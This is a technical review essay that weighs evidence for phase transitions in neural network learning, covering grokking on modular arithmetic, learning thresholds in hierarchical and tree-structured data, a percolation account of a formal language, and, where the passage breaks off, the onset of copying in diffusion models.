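Bi and colleagues based their order parameter for grokking on a network's internal activity instead of its accuracy, because accuracy describes only the network's answers, not the internal reorganisation that comes with grokking. They measured this activity on arithmetic tables of different sizes to find out whether the transition sharpens as the table grows.

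### The task and the order parameter

The main task is addition modulo a prime p. Modulo 53, for example, 40 + 20 gives 7. The addition table has p² equations, and the network predicts each answer from p classes.

The size variable is p, because increasing it enlarges the task without changing the architecture. Bi and colleagues use only primes so that the tables differ only in size. Modulo 12, for example, the sum of two even numbers is always even, so the even numbers form a smaller table inside the large one. A prime modulus has no such smaller tables. The control parameter is f, the fraction of the p² equations in the training set.

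To get the order parameter, they run each network on up to 7,600 equations from outside the training set. Just before its output layer, the network represents each equation as a list of 128 numbers, or a point in a space of 128 dimensions. The covariance matrix of these points has 128 eigenvalues, each of which is the variance of the points along one of 128 perpendicular directions. With the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, the order parameter is

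m = ln[(λ₁ + … + λ₅) / (λ₆ + … + λ₁₂₈)].

The value of m is 0 when the first five directions hold half of the variance, 2.2 when they hold 90%, and 4.6 when they hold 99%. Earlier research on modular arithmetic found that networks that learn the rule represent the numbers with regular waves, so a few directions should hold most of the variance. In networks that have only memorised the training equations, the variance is more spread out.

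Bi and colleagues describe the cutoff of five as a practical choice. A cutoff of three led to the same conclusions, while a cutoff of ten separated the two states less well. Each wave needs two directions, one for its sine and one for its cosine, so five directions hold only two and a half waves. A network that solved the task perfectly with six equally strong waves would therefore have a negative m.

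Every experiment used the same two-layer transformer. The coarse grid combined 13 primes from 53 to 251 with ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. With 50 random starts for each combination, addition took 6,500 training runs. Subtraction and multiplication used the same grid. A finer grid, for addition only, combined six primes from 149 to 397 with eleven fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, which took another 3,300 runs.

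### What the runs showed

In the raw curves on the coarse grid, m rises gradually with f for small primes and more steeply for large ones, always in the same low range of f. The curves for large primes also reach higher values of m, but Bi and colleagues stress that m also climbs over a narrower range of f.

They then calculated a Binder cumulant from the 50 runs at each combination of p and f, and looked for the values of f where the curves for two primes cross. The crossings clustered around f = 0.390 on the coarse grid and 0.418 on the fine one, and did not drift significantly with 1/p on either grid.

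They compared two laws for the peak height of the susceptibility, which here measures how much m varies between runs. One is a power of p, as expected at a transition. The other, A(1 − e^(−bp)), levels off, as expected at a smooth crossover. They scored the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is n ln(SS/n) + 2k for n points, k fitted parameters and a sum of squared errors SS, with lower scores being better. Both laws have two parameters, so their scores differ only through SS. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 on the coarse grid and 16.8 on the fine one. With one peak per prime, this means the levelling law's SS was about 2.4 times the power law's on the coarse grid and 16 times on the fine one.

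| | Coarse grid (p = 53 to 251) | Fine grid (p = 149 to 397) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing point f_c | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC advantage of the power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder cumulant, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The last row concerns whether the transition is continuous or first-order. On the coarse grid, the minimum of the cumulant extrapolates to about zero, which Bi and colleagues take as tentative evidence for a continuous transition. On the fine grid, the minimum is negative for the two largest primes, 307 and 397, which may indicate a first-order transition. But a first-order transition should also split the runs near f_c into a group with low m and a group with high m, and they found only one peak in the distribution of m.

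They conclude that grokking in this network behaves like a transition rather than a smooth crossover, but they leave open whether it is continuous or first-order. They also name the results that would have counted against this conclusion: curves that didn't sharpen, crossings that drifted steadily, or a susceptibility peak that levelled off.

### The collapse that failed

Bi and colleagues also tried to collapse the addition curves from the coarse grid by searching for the best values of β/ν and 1/ν. The fit gave a χ² per degree of freedom below 0.01, but this number, like Houdayer and Hartmann's S, should be close to 1. A value of 0.01 means the typical point lies within a tenth of an error bar of the curve, far closer than independent measurements with correct error bars would lie.

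Bi and colleagues suspect overfitting or too narrow a range of sizes. Error bars that are too large would also make χ² too small. For instance, if they showed the spread of the 50 runs rather than the uncertainty of their average, χ² would be 50 times too small. Whatever the cause, the near-perfect match is weak evidence that the scaling form is right.

They also estimated 1/ν from pairs of primes, and the results ranged from 0.5 to 3.0. Doubling p would narrow the transition by a factor of 1.4 at the low end of this range and 8 at the high end. Some of the scatter is unavoidable when the primes are close together. The ratio of the slopes of two curves at their crossing should equal the ratio of the primes raised to the power 1/ν, so a 10% error in the slope ratio would shift 1/ν by about 0.9 for 53 and 59, but by only 0.06 for 53 and 251.

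Combinations of exponents that should obey fixed relations also failed to converge, and the exponents for addition, subtraction and multiplication differed by more than their statistical errors. Bi and colleagues couldn't fit a correction term because their primes span only a factor of 7.5. The fine grid covers only a factor of 2.7, over which the transition would narrow by a factor of just 1.6 if ν were 2. They therefore don't claim any exponents until larger primes and finer grids are available. I think this is the right decision, but it means the case for a transition rests on the raw sharpening, the crossings and the growing fluctuations.

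### How well the crossings locate f_c

The estimate of f_c moved by 0.028 between the two grids, more than the spread of 0.019 on the fine grid. Bi and colleagues give a third value, 0.411, from an earlier analysis of the coarse addition runs. They call it a rough locator and prefer 0.390, which comes from the crossings they judged to belong to the main group. The choice of crossings alone therefore moved the estimate by 0.021.

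Part of the shift between grids may come from their spacing. The coarse grid has no fractions between 0.40 and 0.50, so any crossing in that range is estimated by linear interpolation. The shift may also come from larger tasks, because f_c may increase with p. Four of the six primes on the fine grid also appear on the coarse one, so comparing f_c between grids for those four alone would help to separate the two explanations.

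The smaller spread on the fine grid is also less impressive than it looks, because the grid covers only 0.36 to 0.46 and crossings outside that range can't appear. Crossings scattered evenly across the range would have a standard deviation of 0.029. If the reported spread of 0.019 is a standard deviation, it is only about a third smaller. Bi and colleagues do say that the spread is a coarse guide and not a confidence interval.

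The 40,000-step limit could matter about as much. If training time depends on the amount of data as steeply as it does in Power and colleagues' permutation task, doubling the limit would lower f_c by about 0.02.

Using a single data split for each combination of p and f is probably a smaller problem for f_c. Random sampling of the equations would make thresholds vary between splits by roughly 0.5/p. If the actual variation is about that large, a new split would move the curve by about 0.009 at p = 53 and 0.001 at p = 397.

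Multiplication and addition should have similar thresholds, because the network receives only bare symbols and the two tasks have nearly the same structure. Without zero, the table for multiplication modulo p is the table for addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Modulo 5, for example, renaming 1, 2, 4 and 3 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 turns 2 × 4 = 3 into 1 + 2 = 3. Bi and colleagues found thresholds of 0.431 for multiplication and 0.411 for addition in the same analysis. The gap could come from the zeros, or from the smaller tables that exist because p − 1 is even, but choosing different crossings changes the estimate by at least as much.

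Subtraction had a higher threshold, 0.465. One possible reason is that x + y and x × y don't depend on the order of the numbers, so a training equation also gives the answer with x and y swapped, which isn't the case for subtraction. Bi and colleagues say they can't identify the cause from their data.

### A cumulant that depends on the zero point

The Binder cumulant has another weakness here. Bi and colleagues describe m as positive, but m is the logarithm of a ratio, so it is negative whenever that ratio is below 1. If the variance were spread evenly over all 128 directions, m would be ln(5/123), or −3.2.

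The sign matters less than the choice of zero. An equally sensible order parameter would compare the average of the first five eigenvalues with the average of the other 123. This would multiply the ratio by 24.6, adding 3.2 to m in every run. The differences between runs would stay the same, but the cumulant would change because it depends on ⟨m⁴⟩ and ⟨m²⟩, which are measured from zero.

Suppose m follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has a single peak at zero and a long tail. Then ⟨m²⟩ = 2 and ⟨m⁴⟩ = 24, so U = 1 − 24/12 = −1. Adding 3.2 to every value raises U to 0.56. A cumulant can therefore be negative without two peaks, and changing the convention for where m is zero can make it positive. The negative minima on the fine grid are therefore weak evidence for a first-order transition.

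The same objection applies to the crossings. They mark the critical point only if m obeys the scaling form, in which size enters through a factor that multiplies the order parameter. If the ratio of eigenvalues grows as a power of p, its logarithm instead gains an additive term proportional to ln p, which doesn't cancel in the cumulant. Subtracting the average of m before taking the moments would remove both problems, though the curves might cross less clearly.

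### One rival for the growing fluctuations

The susceptibility depends only on the variance of m, so adding a constant to m does not change it. The difficulty is that Bi and colleagues compared the power law with A(1 − e^(−bp)), which starts out proportional to p and then bends downwards, so it can never grow faster than p. If the peak grows faster than p over the measured range, this law fits badly even if the peak would level off at larger sizes. An S-shaped curve, which speeds up before levelling off, would be a fairer alternative, though it needs at least one more parameter. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one simple alternative and not every possible crossover.

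The variance peak could also grow with p without the transition getting sharper. Suppose that near f_c half of the runs have grokked and half haven't, and that the two groups differ in m by D. The variance is then about D²/4. If D increases with p, as the higher curves for large primes suggest it might, so does the peak. Dividing the variance by D² would correct for this. A more direct test would be to measure, for each prime, the range of f over which m climbs from 10% to 90% of its full rise.

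### A first-order theory

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a first-order transition for two simpler models, each a network with one hidden layer. The theory assumes that training adds random noise to every step and continues until the weights reach equilibrium.

In the first model, the network learns a target function that depends on its d inputs through a single direction. Let Φ be the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and that direction. The probability of finding a unit with overlap Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where S is a function that doesn't grow with d, so for large d nearly all units sit at the lowest points of S. Its shape depends on

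u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden units, σ² the strength of the noise and σ_a² a constant that sets the size of the output weights. When u is small, the lowest point is at Φ = 0, and the units ignore the direction. At u ≈ 30, for the target that Rubin and colleagues studied, two more points near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 become equally low.

Over a range of u, units that have switched coexist with units that haven't, much as droplets coexist with vapour when a gas condenses in a closed container. The units coexist because each one that picks up the direction reduces the network's error, so switching another unit reduces it by less. At larger u, all the units switch.

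Rubin and colleagues checked this with ensembles of 200 trained networks, starting from 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. They increased all three together and reduced σ_a² so that u depended only on the noise, which they varied to cross the transition. The transition, at a noise strength of about 0.18, sharpened as the systems grew. This is also a finite-size test, but Bi and colleagues define size differently and enlarge only the task.

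The second model is addition modulo a prime P. The theory keeps its form if the number of hidden units grows as P⁴, so doubling P requires 16 times as many units. This rule is for a different architecture and may not apply to transformers, but it suggests that increasing P at a fixed width can change more than the size of the system.

For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved the theory's equations numerically at P = 401 and didn't train networks. As the noise falls from 0.227 to 0.175, the two kinds of unit coexist and the error shrinks by about 30%. The calculation uses all P² addition problems, so there is no held-out set and no memorisation phase. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation removes the generalisation side of grokking and keeps only feature learning. The theory therefore explains how useful features can appear abruptly, but not why they appear so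 late in training.

Bi and colleagues say that their negative cumulants leave a first-order transition possible, but that their single-peaked distributions show no coexistence. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, however, coexistence occurs between units within one network. Every run could therefore contain a similar mixture of switched and unswitched units, which would give a quantity measured on the whole network a single peak across runs. A better test of this theory would be to look for two groups among the hidden units of a single network.

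### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that grokking isn't a phase transition in the thermodynamic sense. A glass forms when a liquid cools so quickly that its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement, which then relaxes very slowly. In their account, training lowers the error on the training set so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorising state, and grokking is the slow relaxation that follows.

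They tested this on a one-layer transformer with p = 67 and half of the table in the training set. For each combination of training loss and held-out accuracy, they estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of parameter settings that produce that combination. Ordinary sampling would almost never reach the rare combinations, so their algorithm keeps a running estimate of the entropy and pushes the parameters away from combinations it has already visited, eventually covering them all.

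They reasoned that at a first-order transition, a region of low entropy should separate memorising from generalising networks. They found no such region in either of the two tasks that showed grokking. They also found that the held-out accuracy of the most common networks changes continuously with training loss, whereas a first-order transition would produce a jump. They conclude that their results overturn Rubin and colleagues' claim, and suggest that the disagreement comes from differences in architecture and training data.

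That conclusion is too strong for measurements at one size. Every finite system changes continuously, and the barrier at a first-order transition grows with size, so it can be hard to see in a small system. The training fraction, f = 0.5, is also well above Bi and colleagues' f_c, and the barrier may already have disappeared there. Zhang and colleagues also treat training loss as energy, and even a first-order transition looks gradual when plotted against energy. For example, as ice absorbs heat at its melting point, the liquid fraction rises steadily from 0 to 1.

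Their evidence about the delay is stronger. When they fixed the overall size of the weights, grokking largely disappeared and the network stayed close to the highest-entropy states throughout training. They also built an optimiser, WanD, that adds noise and favours high-entropy states. It learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps, as the standard optimiser did, but with almost no gap between fitting the training equations and solving the held-out ones. The delay therefore depends heavily on how the optimiser moves through parameter space.

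Zhang et al. and Bi et al. could both be partly right, because slow relaxation can explain the delay within a run while f determines whether the network eventually generalises. Bi et al. argue that shared crossings and growing fluctuations fit a transition better than a general slowdown. But if relaxation takes longer at smaller f, the limit on training steps creates its own threshold in f, which longer runs would lower.

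### Later experiments

Two later studies also vary p, but they examine how the transition proceeds during training. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) reports that, for seven primes from 23 to 97, the duration of the transition falls as p to the power −1.39 ± 0.20.

Like Bi and colleagues, whom they cite, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used p as the size variable in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*. They fixed f at 0.5 and used the training epoch, one full pass through the training set, as the control parameter. Their network had a single layer of 500 hidden units, and each run used a different random initialization and data split. Across 350 runs at seven values of p, they recorded the epoch at which each run reached 50% held-out accuracy. The spread of these epochs, divided by their mean, shrank as p^(−1/ν) with ν = 1.40. The accuracy curves collapsed best at ν =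 1.50.

Before rescaling, Chen and colleagues centred the curves for each p on the average grokking time for that p. The collapse therefore tests whether the change sharpens relative to that time, which threshold rescaling can't show, but not whether the curves share a critical point. Some of the sharpening could also come from averaging, because random differences cancel out more in larger tables. If the random choice of training equations were the only source of variation, the relative spread would shrink roughly as 1/p, which corresponds to ν = 1.

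Chen and colleagues also predicted ν without comparing different values of p. They arranged the hidden units of trained networks in a line, with strongly interacting units close together, merged neighbouring pairs, and measured how the average interactions changed. In physics, repeating this kind of merging shows how a system looks at increasingly large scales, and the rate at which small differences grow gives the exponents. They obtained ν = 1.444, within about 3% of the direct estimate.

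The agreement is striking, but the prediction rests on little data. Chen and colleagues fitted the effect of merging to 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), and their weighting gives five of them about 97% of the influence. The growth factor that determines ν also came out negative, so they used its absolute value and attributed the negative sign to keeping only two measures of interaction.

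## Rescaling the amount of training data

In many studies, researchers rescale learning curves without looking for a critical point. In threshold rescaling, they find the number of training examples P* that each task requires and plot performance against P/P*, where P is the size of the training set. The curves for different tasks then often coincide.

### What a collapse in P/P* implies

Suppose the curves for tasks of every size N obey

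m(P, N) = G(P/P*(N)),

where G is one fixed function. Let G complete 10% of its rise at u₁ and 90% at u₂. For a task of size N, the climb then runs from u₁P* to u₂P* examples, so its width is (u₂ − u₁)P*. Dividing by P* leaves u₂ − u₁, which doesn't depend on N. Even in the limit of infinite size, the curve is still the smooth function G.

A transition that sharpens needs a second factor:

m(P, N) = F[(P/P* − 1)N^(1/ν)].

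This is the scaling form around a critical point, with P/P* as the control parameter and the critical point at P/P* = 1. The width of the transition relative to P* therefore shrinks as N^(−1/ν). The perceptron's storage curves follow this form, with P* = 2N and ν = 2.

The two formulas agree only if N^(1/ν) stays constant, so a good collapse in P/P* is evidence against sharpening. This evidence is stronger when N spans a wider range. If N spans a factor of 100 and the relative widths agree to within 10%, ν must be at least 48. If N spans a factor of 2.6, the same agreement only requires ν to be above 10.

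A simple check that needs no fitting is to compute, for each size, the ratio of the number of examples at 90% of the rise to the number at 10%. As size increases, this ratio stays constant under threshold rescaling and falls towards 1 at a sharpening transition. Under threshold rescaling, the number of examples needed to reach any given level of performance is a fixed multiple of P*, so the choice of criterion doesn't affect the growth law.

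If a researcher reads P* off each curve separately, the midpoints line up automatically, and the collapse tests only whether the curves have the same shape. If the researcher instead calculates P* from a formula, the collapse also tests whether the formula gives the right positions for the curves.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) derives such a formula for an artificial classification task called the Random Hierarchy Model. The task imitates the nested structure of a picture that contains a face, which contains eyes, which contain edges.

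Each input starts from one of n_c class labels. The label has m representations, each a sequence of s high-level features from a vocabulary of v symbols, and the program picks one at random. Each feature in that sequence has m representations of its own, made of s lower-level features, and the program again picks one at random. After L levels, the input is a string of d = s^L symbols. Representations of the same feature are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. The rules are drawn at random when the task is created and then stay fixed. No sequence can represent two different features.

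Cagnetta and colleagues defined P* as the smallest training set that brings the error on new inputs below a tenth of the error from guessing. With ten classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the criterion is a 9% error. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to each patch of the input, with one more layer than the task has levels. The results followed

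P* ≈ n_c m^L,

and the vocabulary size v made no difference.

For n_c = m = 10, the law gives P* = 10 × 10² = 1,000 examples with two levels and 10 × 10³ = 10,000 with three. If s = 2 and v = 10, the number of possible inputs rises from 10,000 to 100 million, so the network needs a tenth of all inputs with two levels but only one in 10,000 with three. By contrast, in the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues, a network with a single hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs even to reduce its error to 70% of the level of random guessing.

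They also made the networks wide enough that extra width no longer improved accuracy, and trained them until the loss reached a fixed low value instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps. Both choices avoid problems that can distort a collapse.

### Where the threshold comes from

Because the rules are random, a given sequence appears in a particular patch of s neighbouring symbols more often in some classes than in others. Synonyms come from the same higher-level feature, so they share the same pattern of frequencies. A network with enough examples to measure these frequencies could therefore identify synonyms by counting.

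Two quantities determine how many examples are enough:

1. The signal is the true variation in frequency. From one label there are m^L routes down to the patch, and they end on mv different sequences, so each sequence lies on m^L/(mv) routes on average. Random variation in that number has a relative size of (m^L/(mv))^(−1/2).
2. The noise comes from having a finite training set. About P/(n_c m v) examples combine a given class with a given sequence, so the measured frequency has a relative error of (P/(n_c m v))^(−1/2).

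Setting the signal equal to the noise gives P = n_c m^L, and v cancels. In the three-level task above, each sequence lies on ten routes, so the signal is about 32%. With 10,000 examples, ten have a given class and sequence, so the noise is also about 32%. The square-root rule is crude for the two-level task because each sequence lies on only one route. Cagnetta and colleagues claim the law only for large m.

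The argument also explains why the transition does not sharpen. The square of the signal-to-noise ratio is exactly P/P*, so it grows at the same relative rate on every task.

For a simplified case, the whole curve can be worked out. Cagnetta and colleagues considered a network with one hidden layer that sees a single patch and takes one training step. They measured its sensitivity to synonyms, which is how much its internal activity changes when a sequence is swapped for a synonym, divided by the change between two unrelated inputs. A value near 1 means the network treats synonyms as unrelated, and a value near 0 means it treats them as the same. By their estimates, the squared difference between two synonyms is pure noise, proportional to 1/P, and unrelated sequences differ by the same noise plus a signal proportional to 1/P*. The sensitivity is therefore

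S = (1/P)/(1/P + 1/P*) = 1/(1 + P/P*).

| | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold P* for n_c = m = 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Examples at which S = 0.9 | 111 | 1,111 |
| Examples at which S = 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Examples at which S = 0.1 | 9,000 | 90,000 |

The fall from 0.9 to 0.1 takes an 81-fold increase in data for both tasks. This change is gradual, yet the curves coincide when plotted against P/P*. The formula assumes that the training set is a small fraction of the task's inputs, so the value of 9,000 out of 10,000 inputs is unreliable.

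In the deep networks, Cagnetta and colleagues measured the sensitivity of the second layer for tasks with different vocabularies and depths. These curves also coincided when the amount of training data was divided by n_c m^L. The collapse is good evidence that the networks begin to recognise synonyms at the predicted amount of data, but it counts against any sharpening of the transition over the tested sizes. However, each point is an average over ten runs, each with new rules and starting parameters, and this averaging could hide abrupt changes in single runs.

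### How far the law has been tested

The strongest evidence that correlations set the threshold comes from an experiment that removed them. Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the task whose rules spread every feature evenly over the classes. Deep convolutional networks trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs still did little better than guessing, particularly for v above 2. A collapse alone couldn't have shown that correlations set the threshold, since another mechanism might produce the same growth law.

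They also predicted that training one layer at a time, and grouping similar internal representations between steps, would lower the threshold to √n_c m^L, or about 3,200 examples in the three-level task. The threshold falls because this method can combine evidence from all n_c classes. For tasks with n_c = m = v, the method's error curves collapsed better when rescaled by the new threshold than by the old one. The two thresholds differ by a factor of √v, so comparing curves for different vocabulary sizes can distinguish between them.

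The amount of data needed also depends on the network. When s was 2, deep networks without the convolutional structure needed roughly 2^L times as much data as networks with it. With three levels and n_c = m = 10, that is about 80,000 examples instead of 10,000. This factor does not follow from the signal-to-noise argument.

Cagnetta and colleagues also applied the law to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, they estimated a P* between roughly 1,000 and 30,000, comparable with the number of training examples modern networks need. I don't find this very persuasive, because nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms for photographs and the estimate spans a factor of about 27.

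### Linear classifiers on tree data

The signal-to-noise argument gives the order of magnitude of P* but not the learning curve of a fully trained network. In *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data*, Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello (2026) calculated whole learning curves for a simpler hierarchy. A root value of +1 or −1 passes down a binary tree, and each copy flips with probability ε. After ℓ generations there are N = 2^ℓ leaves. A perceptron (a linear classifier) must recover the root value from the leaves.

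A majority vote over the leaves does this nearly as well as possible, but the classifier has to learn from examples that every leaf deserves the same weight. One way to learn it is to multiply each training input by its label and average the results. The number of examples this requires depends on the noise. Let r = 2(1 − 2ε)². For ε between about 0.080 and 0.146,

P* ∝ N^ω, with ω = 1 − 2 log₂ r.

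At ε = 0.12, for example, ω is 0.58, so a tree with a thousand times as many leaves needs about 56 times as many examples. Below ε = 0.080, the required number of examples stops growing with N.

Their result for the limit of infinite depth answers the question of sharpening directly. At fixed noise, the error of this averaging method tends to

⟨Φ(−√(P/P*) c)⟩,

where Φ is again the bell-curve probability and the average runs over c, the majority vote's normalised margin in favour of the correct answer. The only remaining variable is P/P*. Even an infinitely deep tree has a smooth learning curve, and a very gradual one. If c is approximated by a bell curve, going from 10% to 90% of the final improvement at ε = 0.12 takes about 400 times as much data.

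The same model has a true transition when the noise ε is varied. As ε approaches 0.146, the majority vote loses its advantage over guessing, and beyond that value the leaves of an infinitely deep tree carry no information about the root. Garnier-Brun and colleagues estimate the width of this transition in ε as 1/(4√2 log₂ N) for a tree with N leaves, which is 0.018 for a thousand leaves and 0.009 for a million. The transition therefore sharpens as the tree grows, unlike the change seen when the amount of data is varied. However, the width shrinks only in inverse proportion to the tree's depth, log₂ N, which is slower than any power of N.

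Their learning curves also show that one threshold may not describe a whole curve. When the penalty on large weights is weak, the error first falls at around N^ω examples, then rises to a peak at a number of examples proportional to N, where the classifier fits noise, and falls again. Dividing the number of examples by P* lines up the first fall, but the peak moves right as N grows, in proportion to N^(1 − ω).

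The calculation treats the fluctuations unrelated to the majority vote as normally distributed. Its predictions agreed closely with classifiers trained on trees of 64 to 16,384 leaves. But the calculation doesn't prove the law n_c m^L. Garnier-Brun and colleagues say that no one has yet managed to analyze the Random Hierarchy Model in this way.

### A percolation threshold in a formal language

Lubana and colleagues applied threshold rescaling to a small transformer trained on an artificial language. The language has 900 entities, which serve as nouns, and 18,000 properties, both divided equally among ten classes. An entity can have any property in its own class but none from the others. The training data pair each entity with only 15% of the properties it could have. To use the remaining pairs correctly, the network has to infer which class each entity and property belongs to.

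The network sees fresh sentences at every step, so the number of steps measures the amount of data. It learned the grammar first. After about 1,000 steps, it began matching subjects and objects with suitable verbs, and its accuracy on this jumped from near zero to near perfect. Lubana and colleagues also measured whether a descriptive property suits its entity, which they call the descriptive type check. Accuracy on this check stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes until about 10,000 steps, then climbed steadily to 30 to 35%.

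Their explanation uses percolation. Each entity and property is a point, and two points are linked once they have appeared together in the training data. If a man and a lawyer share some properties, the network can infer that the lawyer may have the man's other properties too. Such inferences can extend across a whole cluster of linked points.

To find the threshold, let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties and p the share of pairs the network has seen. A property leads to about p|E| entities, and each of those leads to about p|K| further properties, so two steps multiply the number of properties reached by p²|E||K|. Clusters can spread widely only if this factor exceeds 1, so the threshold is p_c = 1/√(|E||K|), which corresponds to √(|E||K|) pairs. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 pairs out of 16.2 million. Dividing the words into ten classes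 doesn't change the total, because each class needs about 400 pairs.

The number of training steps at the onset should then grow as |K|^0.5 when |E| is fixed. Lubana and colleagues varied |K| from 14,800 to 38,800, divided the number of steps by |K|^0.5, and found that the climbs in the descriptive type check lined up. The number of properties had no effect on how quickly the network learned the grammar or the verbs, which rules out a general slowdown in languages with more words.

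Unscrambling, in which the network must put shuffled words back in order, behaved differently. For sentences that describe an entity, the onset lined up when they divided the amount of training data by |K|^1.5, a much stronger dependence than the theory predicts. They have no explanation for this exponent. With 1,800 entities, it rose close to 2, while the exponent for the type check stayed at 0.5.

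### How strong the percolation evidence is

The tested values of |K| span a factor of only 2.6. Several other accounts of the same task predict similar shifts over that range.

| Assumption | Steps at the onset grow as | Delay from smallest to largest \|K\| |
|---|---|---|
| One sighting links a pair, and guesses spread along chains of any length | \|K\|^0.5 | 1.6 times |
| One sighting links a pair, but guesses pass through only one other entity | \|K\|^0.67 | 1.9 times |
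| A pair must appear four times, and guesses spread along chains of any length | about \|K\|^0.85 | 2.3 times |
| The network memorises a fixed share of all pairs | \|K\| | 2.6 times |

Only the first row is Lubana and colleagues' prediction. The second follows from their remark that percolation is exact only if the network can make unlimited steps of inference. With one intermediate entity, the share of pairs the network can infer is about p³|E||K|, a smooth power of p with no critical point. Curves for different sizes would coincide after threshold rescaling and never sharpen. Whether there is a transition therefore depends on how many steps of inference the network can chain together.

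The third row modifies the original prediction to account for the timing. Each step includes about 32 descriptive sentences, so 4,000 pairs have appeared within roughly 130 steps, long before accuracy starts to climb. Lubana and colleagues assume elsewhere that a network must be shown a pair at least four times to learn it. If so, and if sentences are drawn at random, enough pairs have appeared four times after about 7,300 steps. That is much closer to the observed onset, but it makes the exponent about 0.85, which is wrong, whereas the original prediction gets the exponent right. Their theory predicts only the growth law, so a wrong constant doesn't refute it, but an error of nearly a factor of 100 leaves room for other mechanisms.

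The data might not be precise enough to distinguish these rows. Lubana and colleagues trained three runs for each of 16 values of |K| and chose the exponents by seeing which made the curves line up. If each measured onset had an independent error of 20%, the exponent would have an error of about 0.17. We could still clearly distinguish the type check from unscrambling, but not an exponent of 0.5 from one of 0.67. For the average probability the network gives to suitable properties, Lubana and colleagues say the best exponent lies between 0.5 and 1, and favour 0.5 after comparing plots without vertical rescaling.

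Some of their plots also multiply the vertical axis by a power of |K|. They argue that accuracy measures cluster size only indirectly and may depend on |K| in its own way. This is reasonable, but it adds another free exponent to the collapse. A second method fitted two straight lines to each unscrambling curve and recorded where they met, which gave an exponent of 1.4 instead of 1.5. This supports a strong dependence on |K|, but it covers only unscrambling and uses the same runs.

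Percolation also predicts that the transition sharpens as the system grows, and observing this would be better evidence of a transition. Lubana and colleagues mention the sharpening, but they neither derive its rate nor measure it in their networks. A rough argument suggests that their main experiment couldn't have shown it. Near the threshold, most properties have been seen with at most one entity, and nearly all the others with exactly two. Each property seen with two entities links them, so the problem resembles adding random links between |E| points, where the relative width of the transition shrinks as |E|^(−1/3). Adding properties would move the threshold but leave the relative width unchanged. Doubling the number of entities would narrow it by a factor of about 1.26, which would be hard to detect with three runs per language.

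### Thresholds derived in advance and thresholds fitted afterwards

The exponent 0.5 deserves more confidence than 1.5, even though their plots are equally clear. The percolation argument gives 0.5 without using the training curves, whereas 1.5 was chosen to make the unscrambling curves line up. Over a narrow range of sizes, some power of |K| will align almost any set of curves that have similar shapes and shift steadily to the right.

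The runs with 1,800 entities tested both exponents on new data. The derived exponent stayed the same, but the fitted one changed. If the onset of unscrambling grew as |E|^a |K|^b, doubling |E| would delay every onset by the same factor and leave b unchanged. So either the true law has another form, or the estimates are less precise than they look. Either way, using |K|^1.5 to predict the onset in a much larger language would be risky.

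A derived exponent can also match for the wrong reason. Suppose the onset came after a fixed number of steps plus a number proportional to |K|, with the two parts equal at |K| = 24,000. Between 14,800 and 38,800 properties, the onset would move by a factor of 1.62, as it would under the square-root law, and the two laws would never differ by more than about 3%. This alternative isn't very plausible, because the fixed part would have to be several thousand steps, and the network has learned the grammar and the verbs well before then. But the quality of the collapse can't rule it out. The laws differ much more at 240,000 properties, where the square-root law predicts an onset 3.2 times as late as at 24,000 and the alternative predicts one 5.5 times as late.

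The percolation formula also predicts that, for the same |K|, doubling the number of entities, |E|, delays the rise in the type check by a factor of 1.4. This prediction would be easier to test. Lubana and colleagues already have runs with 900 and 1,800 entities, but each of their collapse plots uses a single value of |E|.

The formula for the Random Hierarchy Model is better supported because it makes more predictions that could fail. It has separate exponents for the number of classes and the number of synonyms, and it predicts that the vocabulary has no effect. It also predicts the threshold's value, about n_c m^L, whereas the percolation argument leaves the constant undetermined. Cagnetta and colleagues present the measured law before the derivation, so readers can't tell which came first. This matters less than usual because the derivation contains no exponent that they could have adjusted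 to fit the measurements.

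## Rescaling training time without a critical point

Researchers can rescale training time in the same way as the amount of data. Training time and the amount of data were equivalent in Lubana and colleagues' experiment, because the network saw fresh sentences at every step. They are separate when a network trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset. The number of steps, τ, can then be the horizontal axis, with the size of the dataset or of the network as the size variable. Each training run gives a whole curve instead of a single point, though the points on a curve are not independent.

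Researchers usually find a characteristic number of steps τ* for each size and plot the curves against τ/τ*. This is threshold rescaling again, so a collapse doesn't show that the change sharpens. The collapse can still help predict, for example, when an image generator will start copying its training images.

### When diffusion models start copying

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, a program adds noise to real images, and the network learns to predict that noise.

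A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels, to find out when copying begins. They generated 10,000 images at each of 40 points in each run. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Other cut-offs gave the same growth law.

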